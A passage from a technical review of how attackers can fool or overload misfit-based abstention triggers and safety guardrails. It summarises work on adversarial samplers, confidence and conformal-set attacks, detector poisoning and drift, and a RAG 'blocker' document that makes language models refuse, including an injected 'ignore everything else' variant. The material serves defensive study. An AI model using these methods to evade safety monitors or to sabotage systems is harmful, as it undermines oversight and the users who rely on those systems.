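| Linear model | 10 numbers | 10 | 2.13 | 0.32 |
| Predators and prey | 2 populations at 50 times | 4 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
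| Handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 3 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Nerve cell | voltage at 200 times | 7 | 36.54 | 1.41 |
| Epidemic | infections at 50 times | 2 | 0.60 | depends on infections |
| Epidemic on a map | 30 × 30 grid | 2 | 0.45 | depends on infections |

Each network was trained on 100,000 simulations, and the attack was then applied to 10,000 new observations per task. In every task, the attack changed the posterior more than random noise of the same size did, and by several orders of magnitude more in all but the linear task. Under stronger attacks, the networks became confident about the wrong hypotheses. Regions that should have contained the true hypothesis with a stated probability contained it much less often.

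The posterior predictive samples matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. In one example, a recording of a nerve cell contained a single voltage spike, and the attack barely changed the recording. Data simulated from the network's posterior after the attack had two spikes, so that posterior would probably fail a posterior predictive check.

Such a failure is spurious only if some other hypothesis fits the altered data. In the digit task, one probably does, because the perturbation is smaller than the noise. By a rough calculation, the largest budget raises the typical sum of squared residuals under the original hypothesis from 784 to 884, in units of the noise variance. The tail probability is then about 0.007, so the hypothesis still passes at a threshold of 0.001. In the nerve cell task, even the smallest budget (1.83) exceeds the typical noise, so an alarm could reflect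 real misfit.

Gloeckler and colleagues also compared the networks with MCMC on tasks where they could compute the likelihood. In the digit and predator–prey tasks, the attacks greatly changed the network's posterior but hardly changed the true posterior. In the epidemic task, the true posterior sometimes changed substantially too. Some altered observations in that task showed infections rising again after almost reaching zero, a pattern the simulator can't produce.

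The vulnerable observations differed between network designs, which suggests that the attacks exploited each network's own errors as well as the model's weaknesses. Some of these observations came from regions with plenty of training data, so more simulations would not necessarily help. Averaging the posteriors of ten networks was about as robust as using one, and adding random noise to the training data helped only slightly, if at all.

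The attack also worked on a model of a crab's nerve network. The model has 31 unknown parameters and produces three voltage traces of 800 points each. But the study did not use a misfit trigger, so it doesn't show how often one would have fired. An attacker trying to force abstention could target the misfit score directly, which might work better than maximising the change in the posterior.

Gloeckler and colleagues left other kinds of amortized inference to future work, so their results don't show how robust a guardrail based on a generative flow network would be. If such a network takes the observation as an input, it could have similar flaws, but because it builds hypotheses from discrete pieces, an attacker might have to compute gradients differently.

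### Making the sampler less sensitive

The defence that Gloeckler and colleagues propose penalises the network during training if its posterior changes quickly with the observation. For a small change δ, the relative entropy between the two posteriors is approximately

½ δᵀ I(x) δ,

where I(x) is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the log-probabilities of the hypotheses respond to each number in the observation.

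Suppose the network's posterior for a single unknown is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its mean moves by 30 for each unit of change in the reading, the Fisher information is (30/0.5)², or 3,600. Changing the reading by 0.1 then moves the mean by 3, which is six standard deviations, and the relative entropy is 18. Training can reduce the relative entropy by making the mean less sensitive to the reading or by widening the posterior. Doubling the standard deviation cuts it to 4.5.

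The matrix's largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the worst direction, but it is slow to compute. The defence instead penalises the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and so is never smaller than the largest one. It estimates the trace from a few samples and averages over successive training steps. In one test, training took five hours with the exact eigenvalue and under two minutes with this approximation.

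The Fisher penalty greatly reduced the attacks' effect on the posterior. It raised average training time for one common design from 60 to 250 seconds. Adversarial training, which generates attacks during training, took 770 seconds, and TRADES, which penalises the difference between posteriors for original and attacked data, took 2,790. Both alternatives protected the networks about as well as the Fisher penalty.

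A moderate penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered data, though only slightly, and tended to make the posteriors too broad. If the penalty is very large, the network returns the prior whatever the observation.

Broad posteriors help a misfit trigger because the samples are more likely to include the right region after an attack. But doubling the width of a posterior in each of ten unknowns spreads the samples over 1,024 times the volume. If K is small, perhaps none of them will fit well, and the trigger may make the AI abstain on ordinary inputs even without an attack. Gloeckler and colleagues did not measure this effect.

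*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) claims to gain robustness without losing accuracy, but it addresses the gap between simulations and reality. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is provably robust to outliers, such as extreme values from faulty instruments. Targeted perturbations can be much smaller than outliers, so a method that handles one may not handle the other.

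### Learned summaries that hide misfit

Many samplers use a summary network to compress an observation into a few numbers. Checking these numbers for misfit is convenient because it works even when the simulator provides no formula for the likelihood. But the network is trained to produce summaries that help identify the hypothesis, so it may discard features that reveal misfit but don't help with that task.

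Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) propose a test of this kind in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. They train a network to summarize simulated data so that the summaries follow a standard normal distribution. The test then measures the distance between the summaries of real and simulated data using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only when two distributions are the same. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit set from further simulations. The test runs before the sampler, so a bad sample can't affect it.

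Their first experiment shows how much the choice of summary matters. Each data set contained 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with unknown means and known variances. Two summary numbers are enough to estimate the two means. A network limited to two summary numbers detected data that contradicted the prior, but it did not detect points with the wrong variance or points contaminated with another kind of noise. A network with four summary numbers detected both.

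A one-dimensional calculation shows why. Suppose the model assumes that the points have a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 3. The average of 100 points then has a sampling error of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The prior already gives the means a standard deviation of 1, so the total spread of the averages grows by only about 4 per cent. But the sample variance rises from about 1 to about 9, when it would usually fluctuate by only 0.14 if the model were correct.

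However, when the variance or noise was wrong, the four-number summary led to worse estimates of the means, while the smaller summary's estimates were hardly affected. Leaving information about a problem out of the summary can protect the estimate, but it also prevents the check from detecting the problem.

The test reliably detected misfit on larger problems when it had several data sets. On a model of COVID-19 in Germany, it almost always detected each of three faulty versions from five time series. But a misfit trigger usually has to judge one input at a time, and with a single series and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected the three versions 99.8, 78.9 and 63.1 per cent of the time. The real German data passed, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was adequate for the period. The pass is fairly weak evidence of adequacy, because a single series from the faulty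 version that was hardest to detect would also have passed 37 per cent of the time.

None of the paper's five experiments included an attacker who optimised data against the test. For a single observation, the score essentially measures how far the summary lies from the centre of a normal distribution. The Mahalanobis detector is similar, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues reduced its performance to chance, so a similar attack might move an anomaly's summary close enough to the centre to pass. An attacker could also move an ordinary observation's summary to a different ordinary value, so that the observation passes the test but the sampler proposes the wrong hypotheses.

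Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train summaries to be insensitive to misfit by adding a penalty when the summary of the observed data lies far from the simulated summaries. If the data are skewed but the model is normal, summarizing the data by mean and skewness would reveal the misfit. Summarizing by mean and variance would hide it, because some normal distribution would match both statistics.

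Robust summaries can greatly improve the estimates. In a model of animal populations, contaminating 10 per cent of the data raised the ordinary method's average error from 2.16 to 7.86, while the error with robust summaries stayed at about 2.2. But a trigger that used the robust summaries would be more likely to accept the contaminated data. Huang and colleagues suggest using their method after a test such as Schmitt and colleagues' has detected misspecification.

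The paper also tested detection separately, using summaries from ordinary training. One detector fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the simulated summaries and flagged summaries that were improbable under it. Another used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The mixture detector worked best, and both beat a baseline that used the error of the sampler's posterior. Half of the 1,000 test data sets came from contaminated simulations, and none came from an attacker trying to evade detection. The paper's "adversarial training" experiment also used heavily contaminated data instead of optimised attacks.

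### One good fit can conceal a missing hypothesis

A sampler can also collapse, meaning it keeps proposing one hypothesis and leaves out others that are just as probable. At a reading of 13, which B and C explain equally well, a collapsed sampler might propose only C, and the trigger would still accept the reading. A posterior predictive check would also pass, because data simulated from C often include readings near 13.

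Omitting B matters if only B predicts harm. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe uses the highest harm probability among the plausible theories, and without B that probability may be too low. An attacker could look for a small change that makes the sampler drop B without making the reading fit any worse. The operator can learn from the trigger's score that at least one proposed hypothesis fits, but not whether the sampler missed others that also fit.

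To test for collapse, the operator can simulate observations from known hypotheses and count how often the sampler's posterior contains the right one (its coverage). This works for ordinary observations, but Gloeckler and colleagues' results show that a sampler with good coverage on ordinary data can still have poor coverage on attacked data.

### Is the sampler or the model at fault?

A failed check can mean that the sampler missed a good hypothesis or that no good hypothesis exists. Schmitt and colleagues therefore call posterior predictive checks only an indirect measure of model misfit, since the checks depend on the quality of the posterior. In the sensor example, testing all three hypotheses distinguishes the two cases:

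| Reading | Sampler proposes | Score from the sample | Score from all hypotheses | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | only A | 4.4 | 0.04 | sampler |
| 20 | only C | 8.7 | 8.7 | model |
| 13 | only C | 0.5 | 0.5 | sampler, undetected |

Both problems can occur together. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of human reaction times, then replaced 10 per cent of the data with fast guesses that the model doesn't cover. The median distance between the network's posterior and one from MCMC rose from 0.25 to 2.66. MCMC fixes the sampler's part of the error, but it still computes the posterior of a model that leaves out fast guesses.

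### Turning the second opinion into a load

The natural remedy is to run slower inference, such as MCMC, on the inputs the trigger flags. Schmitt and colleagues suggest a similar two-step procedure, in which their test first identifies suspicious data sets. If MCMC finds a hypothesis that fits, the system can accept the input and use the new posterior. Otherwise it abstains.

The slow run should not start only from the network's proposals, because a short run may never leave the region where the attacker has sent it. For most of their comparisons, Gloeckler and colleagues started 100 chains from the prior. An alternative that needs less computation is importance sampling, which reweights the network's samples using the prior and the likelihood. If one sample in 100 is C and the rest are A, reweighting will recover C at a reading of 14.1, but it can't recover C if none of the samples are C.

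All these methods need a likelihood that the system can compute or approximate, and some simulators don't provide one. The procedure doesn't detect collapse unless the operator also reruns some accepted inputs.

Slow inference also takes a lot of computing time. Schmitt and colleagues cite a study of more than a million data sets for which MCMC would have taken years. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs an hour, flags 10 of them, and needs a minute of MCMC for each flagged input. One machine can handle 60 flagged inputs an hour, so these 10 take ten minutes. If an attacker makes the system flag another 500 inputs an hour, the backlog grows by 450 an hour. After a day, 10,800 inputs are waiting, and a new one waits more than a week.

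This attack doesn't require a wrong answer from the slow method. Each altered input can have a good explanation that MCMC would eventually find, but if the operator abstains when a time limit expires, the attacker can still force abstention. If the system instead accepts inputs it has not had time to check, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless inputs and then submit an anomalous one.

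## How are ordinary inputs made to trigger abstention?

Misleading a learned sampler can make a system abstain when it shouldn't, but a system that tests every hypothesis is vulnerable too. An attacker can alter an ordinary input until it really does fit badly, or until the system is no longer confident enough to give an answer it already has. These attacks happen while the system is running and don't change the model. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a different case, in which a model's owner can add artificial uncertainty during training.

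### Making normal images improbable

The experiment closest to forcing a misfit trigger to fire used models of the images themselves. Choi and colleagues tested Glow, a flow model that converts an image, through a series of reversible steps, into a list of numbers that should follow a standard normal distribution. Because the steps are reversible, the model can calculate the image's exact density. The negative logarithm of that density works much like the misfit score of a trigger with a single hypothesis, although the trigger uses tail probabilities.

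*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) begins with a linear flow model, which fits a normal distribution to the data. If the measurements are independent and have equal variance, the most damaging change of a given size moves the observation directly away from the mean.

In high dimensions, an attacker can trigger abstention by changing each measurement slightly. Suppose a hypothesis predicts 3,072 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary observation lies about 55.4 from the mean, and the tail probability falls below 0.001 at a distance of about 57.6. The attacker can cover the difference of 2.2 by increasing every deviation from the mean by 4 per cent, which changes a typical measurement by 0.04 standard deviations. With the single sensor, the attacker had to move a perfectly fitting reading by 3.29 standard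 deviations.

Real pixels are not independent, which helps the attacker further. Pope and colleagues show that, for an observation at the mean, the density falls fastest in the direction where the data vary least. Suppose the brightness of two neighbouring pixels usually differs by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening both by 8/255 leaves the difference unchanged, but brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount changes it by 0.063, or more than six standard deviations. A person would hardly notice this change.

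Pope and colleagues then used PGD to lower the density of normal images under real flow models. They measured the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. A higher figure means a less probable image. The table gives averages for Glow.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.4 | 2.4 |
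| 1/255 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2/255 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4/255 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

Even the smallest budget added 2.9 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, making the image's density about 10²⁶⁸⁰ times lower. RealNVP, another flow model, gave similar results. On photographs of faces, 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised its average from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per value, while random noise raised it only to 5.8.

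A few extreme images may dominate the two-million average, since a photograph of a frog that Pope and colleagues use as an illustration went only from 1.6 to 150 at the same budget. They also set no threshold, so they don't report the share of images that a trigger would have refused. Still, a threshold lenient enough to accept most of the attacked images would accept many other inputs too. A typicality test would not help either, because it also refuses images whose density is unusually low.

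Testing more hypotheses might not help much. In the sensor example, the hypotheses predict different values for the only measurement, so moving a reading of 12 away from B's mean moves it towards A's or C's. But hypotheses about what a photograph shows may differ on the subject and still all predict that neighbouring pixels are similar. An attacker who disturbs that regularity makes the photograph improbable under all of them at once. Pope and colleagues attacked one model at a time, so their experiments do not show whether a single attack would work against several.

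### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

Many systems abstain because of low confidence instead of poor fit. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack such systems while leaving every predicted label as it was. For each image, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in the label it predicts.
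2. If the label is correct, change every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, use the direction that raises the confidence.
3. If this changes the label, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times.
4. If the label still changes, leave the image alone.

A network might label a photograph of a cat "cat" with a probability of 0.95 before the attack and 0.55 after it. The label is still right, but a system that requires 0.9 now abstains. An operator who monitors only the network's accuracy sees nothing unusual.

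Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with five standard networks. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels and takes gradients from ten substitute ResNet50 networks. The table shows the selective risk in per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage. The budgets apply to pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3/255. The last column shows the network's overall error rate, which is also the average selective risk when images are refused at random.

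| Network | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 24.0 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 22.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 22.9 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 26.5 |

At the largest budget, all five networks did worse than if they had refused at random. At a budget of 0.005, only ResNet50 did worse than that, probably because the substitutes shared its architecture. An attacker with full access does more damage at 0.005. Under that attack, EfficientNetB0 still labelled 77.7 per cent of the images correctly, but almost all of the 20 per cent of predictions in which it was most confident were wrong.

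Ensembles resisted the attack somewhat better. For five ResNet50 networks whose predictions were averaged, a budget of 0.005 raised the average selective risk from 6.4 to 27.9 per cent with matching substitutes, and to 18.2 per cent with substitutes of other types. Larger ensembles were more resilient, but using 30 passes instead of 10 with Monte Carlo dropout made no clear difference.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. One version accepted 64.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.12 per cent of those wrong. After a white-box attack on the abstention output, the error rate rose to 7.5 per cent with the same share of images accepted. Attacking the ordinary class probabilities instead gave an error rate of 8.0 per cent, so an attacker may not need to know how the system decides to abstain.

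These figures combine the effects on right and wrong answers. They are also calculated with the share of accepted images held fixed, so they do not measure how many right answers a system with a fixed threshold would refuse. An attacker who only wants refusals can simply lower the confidence of every prediction.

An attacker who can change an input's label can, with the same budget, make a system that requires a confidence above 0.5 refuse the input. Suppose some change within the budget turns "cat" into "dog". If the attacker applies the change gradually, the leading class must at some point tie with another, and two tied classes cannot both have a probability above 0.5. The partial change is smaller than the full one, so it is also within the budget. The argument does not extend to a test of fit, because an image on the border between two classes may fit both well.

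### Inflating the set of possible labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. The set includes every label whose score clears a threshold calculated from held-out examples. The guarantee assumes that those examples and the new inputs are statistically interchangeable. Researchers call the guaranteed share "coverage", but the term has a different meaning in selective prediction.

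A set that contains every possible label always includes the right one but gives no information, so returning it amounts to abstaining. Smaller sets can have the same effect, depending on what the system has to decide. A set of two dog breeds is enough for counting dogs, but a set containing "benign" and "malignant" gives a doctor no new information. If a system acts only when the set contains exactly one label, every larger set is an abstention.

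Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that standard attacks on the label can be enough to produce prediction sets containing nearly every class. They tested three conformal methods on networks without adversarial training. For two of the methods, they used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Sets for normal images averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Under attack, all three methods returned sets with almost as many labels as there were classes.

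*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to make prediction sets as large as possible. The attacker does not know the operator's threshold, so the attack counts the classes that score at least as high as the correct one. Any set that includes the correct label must also include all of these. The count is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth function of the gap between the two scores. It then changes the image to make the total as large as possible. The attacker needs to know the correct label.

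Bao and colleagues ran the attack for ten steps with a budget of 8/255 and a target coverage of 90 per cent. All their networks had some form of adversarial training. TRADES penalises changes in the prediction under attack, and MART gives some training examples more weight than others. The table shows the average number of labels in a set.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | PGD, 40 steps | Set-size attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | PGD, 40 steps | Set-size attack |
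|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 | 8.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 8.7 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

Coverage stayed close to 90 per cent throughout. If no set has more than ten labels, an average of 5.40 labels per set means that at least 48 per cent of the sets contain more than one. On a network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method, the attack raised the average from 2.00 to 7.29, so by the same reasoning at least 69 per cent of the sets contained more than one label. However, the special objective added little to what ordinary PGD had achieved.

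Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, which affects how their results should be interpreted. Suppose an operator calibrates on normal images and includes every class that scores at least 0.6. A photograph scores 0.9 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for frog, so the set contains only "cat". If an attacker changes the scores to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, no class reaches 0.6 and the set is empty. Had the operator calibrated on attacked images, the threshold might have been 0.25, and the set would contain all three labels. A system that acts only when the set contains a single label would abstain in both cases, but the attack enlarges the set only in the second.

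An operator might choose the second kind of calibration to keep the coverage guarantee under attack. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how coverage depends on the strength of the attack used in calibration. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), changing only the new inputs can also enlarge the prediction sets while preserving coverage. To do this, the attacker has to push wrong labels above the threshold while keeping the correct label above it.

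### Planting a document that blocks an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a collection of documents. The system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings, then gives the model the question and the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. If the documents don't contain the answer, the system should reply that it doesn't know.

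Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, made a system abstain even though its document collection contained the answer. Their attacker adds one document to the collection and can keep editing it, but cannot see or change the others. The attacker can query the system and read its replies, but does not know which language model or embedding it uses. A business owner might use this attack to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

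The planted document, called a blocker, starts with a copy of the question so that the system retrieves it. The system did so more than 97 per cent of the time, and never retrieved a blocker for a different question. The rest is 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), all exclamation marks at first. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there and puts the question to the system each time. The attacker keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, such as "I don't know. The context does not provide enough information". The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries for each answer blocked.

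The researchers tried this on six open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of two large collections. The system retrieved five documents per question, so most of what the model read was still genuine. When the target reply was "not enough information", the attack blocked 31 to 69 per cent of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the embedding and the collection. With the other two target replies, which claimed that an answer would be harmful or misleading, the overall range was 28 to 73 per cent.

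Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19 per cent. The researchers also optimised blockers directly against larger commercial models of the time. These blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ten questions are too few to show whether larger models are harder to block.

A simpler blocker tells the model to ignore everything else and say it doesn't know. It succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time, but it depends on the model obeying instructions in retrieved text, which developers try to prevent. The optimised version contains no instruction. A third kind, written by GPT-4, only claims that the facts are unclear. For a question about where a film was shot, the document contained the phrase "specific details are elusive", and the system gave no answer. Such documents blocked at most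 53 per cent of questions when the attack aimed to make the system reply that information was missing.

None of this is misfit in the strict sense. If the possible answers are the hypotheses and the documents are the data, misfit means that no answer can account for the documents. Missing information means that the documents fit several answers equally well, as when two sensor hypotheses explained the reading of 13. In the experiments neither condition held, because the genuine documents still supported the answer. The models also had no explicit score to attack. They refused in text, often not in the words the attacker was aiming for.

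But the attack method would carry over to a misfit trigger, because one added observation can spoil the fit of a whole set. Suppose four sensors read 14 and an attacker installs a fifth that reads 20. The average becomes 15.2 and the sum of squared residuals 28.8, well above the limit of 18.5 for a threshold of 0.001. Similarly, a blocker's 50 near-random tokens are very improbable as text. If a trigger checked all the retrieved documents together, those tokens could make the system abstain, as the attacker intends. The system would do better to discard the odd document and answer from the others.

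Refusals caused by apparent danger are a separate case. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) halted simulated robots by adding phrases such as "thermal runaway detected in motor" to their audio input. The robots' models understood these phrases.

### Which direction is easier?

How much an input must be changed depends largely on how far its score starts from the threshold. Operators usually set the threshold at the edge of the ordinary scores, for instance so that 5 per cent of ordinary inputs exceed it, so most ordinary inputs start fairly close to it. Anomalies can start at any distance beyond it. In the example with 3,072 measurements, an ordinary observation has to move by only 2.2 to be refused, while an anomaly whose deviations are twice as large as predicted has to move by 53 to be accepted. But an anomaly just over the threshold needs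 almost no change, and the images of house numbers that Choi and colleagues showed to Glow needed no change at all.

Forcing abstention has a further advantage over preventing it when a hypothesis makes many predictions about an input, because a good fit requires the input to match nearly all of them, while breaking a few is enough for a bad fit. The results of Pope and colleagues are consistent with this. A perturbation budget of 1/255 nearly doubled the average score of normal CIFAR-10 images, while images of random noise reached normal scores only at 8/255. The comparison is rough, because the evidence for noise is a few example images, and noise is about as far from a photograph as an image can be.

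The evidence for confidence and entropy is similar. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack did much of its damage with perturbation budgets too small for most attacks that change the predicted label, and Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise a digit classifier's entropy than to lower it.

Forcing abstention is harder when the hypotheses together cover every value an attacker can reach. With one measurement and a dozen well-spaced hypotheses, evasion is probably the easier attack. The regression that Arce and colleagues attacked was also hard to push towards abstention. Both cases have few dimensions, which leaves an attacker few regularities to break. No experiment has yet tested both forced abstention and evasion at the same budget against a trigger with many hypotheses.

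Attacks that aim only to cause a wrong label don't reliably show whether uncertainty is easier to raise or lower, because their effect on it varies. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on 16 datasets. Three attacks made it less accurate and less uncertain on most of them. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), PGD and the fast gradient sign method sharply raised the uncertainty of a landmine classifier. An input pushed from one label to another passes through a region of low confidence, and an attack may stop there or continue until the network is confident again.

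In practice, access to the input may matter more than the size of the change. Someone who wants an anomaly accepted usually submits it personally, and one success may be enough. Someone who wants to force abstentions has to tamper with other people's inputs, and each success adds only one review to the operator's work, so serious harm takes many successes. A sudden rise in refusals is also easy to notice. Shafran and colleagues' attacker avoids much of this difficulty because a single document blocks the answer for everyone who asks the targeted question, and an occasional "I don't know" from a language model does not seem unusual.

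## Can the trigger be corrupted before the system is used?

A misfit trigger compares each input with a standard it has already learned, so anyone who can shape that standard can influence what the system refuses. An outsider might plant or delete training data, or tamper with the calibration data that set the threshold. The owner can simply train the system to refuse certain people.

### Making an anomaly familiar

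The simplest way to get an anomaly accepted later is to put similar ones in the training data. Suppose a sensor normally produces readings around 14 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker replaces 1 per cent of the training data with readings around 20. A model that perfectly learns this data predicts a large cluster at 14 and a small one at 20. Under that model, the whole small cluster and the outer tails of the large one are at least as improbable as a reading of 20. Together they make up about 1.2 per cent of readings, so the tail probability of 20 is 0.012, well above the threshold of 0.001. Without the planted data, it would be about two in a billion.

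The planted share of the data only has to exceed the threshold α, provided the model learns the small cluster and doesn't treat it as noise. Ordinary readings are hardly affected, because their predicted probability falls by about 1 per cent. Planting data therefore works much better for evading a test of fit than for forcing abstentions.

### A standard that drifts

Many anomaly detectors keep learning while they run, because what counts as normal changes. Network traffic, for example, varies with the time of day. If the detector learns only from inputs it accepts, an attacker can't start by submitting the anomaly itself, but can submit inputs that move gradually closer to it.

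Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that keeps a running mean of past inputs and refuses any input that lies more than a fixed radius from it. After accepting a reading, the detector updates the mean:

new mean = old mean + (reading − old mean) / n

Here n is the size of the detector's memory. Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker's best strategy is to submit a reading exactly at the edge of the accepted range, on the side nearest the target. The detector accepts it, the mean moves slightly, and the edge moves with it. The attacker then submits a reading at the new edge.

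In the sensor example, let the mean start at 14, with a radius of 3.29 and a memory of 100. The attacker wants the detector to accept a reading of 20. Each planted reading moves the mean by 3.29/100, or 0.0329.

| Planted readings so far | Mean | Highest accepted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 | 17.29 |
| 1 | 14.03 | 17.32 |
| 40 | 15.32 | 18.61 |
| 83 | 16.73 | 20.02 |

Each planted reading falls within the detector's accepted range when it arrives, but after 83 of them the range has shifted far enough to include a reading of 20. The shift also causes false alarms. The range now begins at 13.44, so the detector refuses about 29 per cent of genuine readings, which are still centred on 14.

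A detector that gives equal weight to all past readings is harder to move, because each new reading counts for less than the one before, but it also adapts slowly to genuine changes. After i planted readings, the mean has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, compared with i/n radii under the rule above. The difference is small for a nearby target such as 20, which takes about 128 planted readings instead of 83. For a target of 50, the number rises from 995 to about 2.1 million.

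These figures assume that every new reading comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, genuine readings keep pulling the mean back, and the pull grows as the mean moves away. When the mean has moved by D radii, the two forces balance if

ν = (1 − ν) · D, so D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the readings can shift the mean by an expected 0.053 radii at most, or 0.17 in the example, however long the attack lasts. Getting 20 accepted requires a shift of 0.82 radii, for which the attacker would need to control about 45 per cent of all readings.

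This limit holds only while the detector keeps learning from genuine readings, because they pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops the learning and restores a safe version if false alarms exceed a set rate. With that rate set at 0.1 per cent, an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the readings can move the mean by only 0.054 radii. This works only if the operator can tell false alarms from real anomalies, for instance by regularly testing the detector on a trusted set of ordinary inputs.

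Kloft and Laskov also tried the attack on real web traffic, using a detector that had learned from 250 genuine requests. Each new request replaced the stored one most similar to it. They took one malicious request from each of 20 classes of attack and shifted the detector's mean towards it. An attacker with full control of the new traffic needed at most about 88 requests, or 35 per cent of the original 250, before the detector accepted the malicious one.

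A Bayesian system that updates its hypotheses from past inputs could drift in a similar way. Weighing the hypotheses using only earlier data prevents an input from influencing its own check, but this doesn't help if the attacker also supplied the earlier data.

### Deleting and copying genuine data

An attacker can also change the posterior without inventing any data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can only delete or copy genuine records. Each record gets a weight of 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it is unchanged, and 2 if it appears twice. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times the product of the records' likelihoods, each raised to the power of that record's weight.

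The attacker chooses a target posterior and a maximum number of changes. To find the most useful changes, the attacker draws one set of hypotheses from the current posterior and another from the target, then compares how well the two sets explain each record. Records that the current posterior explains better are candidates for deletion, and records that the target explains better are candidates for copying. The attacker makes some changes, draws new samples and repeats the comparison. The attacker must be able to sample from both posteriors but doesn't need a formula for either.

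Suppose a system must choose between hypothesis B, with a mean of 12, and hypothesis C, with a mean of 14, and its past readings are 12.0, 12.8, 13.1, 13.3 and 13.4. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, C has a posterior probability of 0.31. Deleting the 12.0 raises this to 0.77, and then duplicating the 13.4 raises it to 0.88. Every remaining value comes from a genuine reading and lies within 1.2 standard deviations of C's mean, so a test of fit detects no problem.

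Large data sets can be just as fragile. Carreau and colleagues attacked an analysis of a microcredit trial among 16,560 businesses in Mexico. In the original posterior, the average effect on profit was −4.71, and the 95 per cent interval just included zero. After they made 20 deletions and copies, affecting 0.12 per cent of the records, the average was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would probably have concluded from the altered data that the loans raised profits.

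The attack can also be selective. In a model of house prices in Boston, changing about 7 per cent of 404 records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but hardly changed the estimated effect of a house's age. Simulations showed that noisy data are easier to manipulate, because outliers have more influence on the result. Removing duplicates would stop the copying but also discard genuine duplicates, and the attacker could still delete records.

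These attacks targeted estimates, and Carreau and colleagues did not test a misfit trigger. But the posterior determines which hypotheses the trigger tests. If an attacker reduces C's posterior probability to one in a thousand, a sample of 100 hypotheses will omit C about nine times out of ten. When it does, the system will abstain on a reading of 15.5, which is 3.5 standard deviations from B's mean but only 1.5 from C's. In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, the same method might exclude the one theory that predicts harm.

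### Moving the threshold

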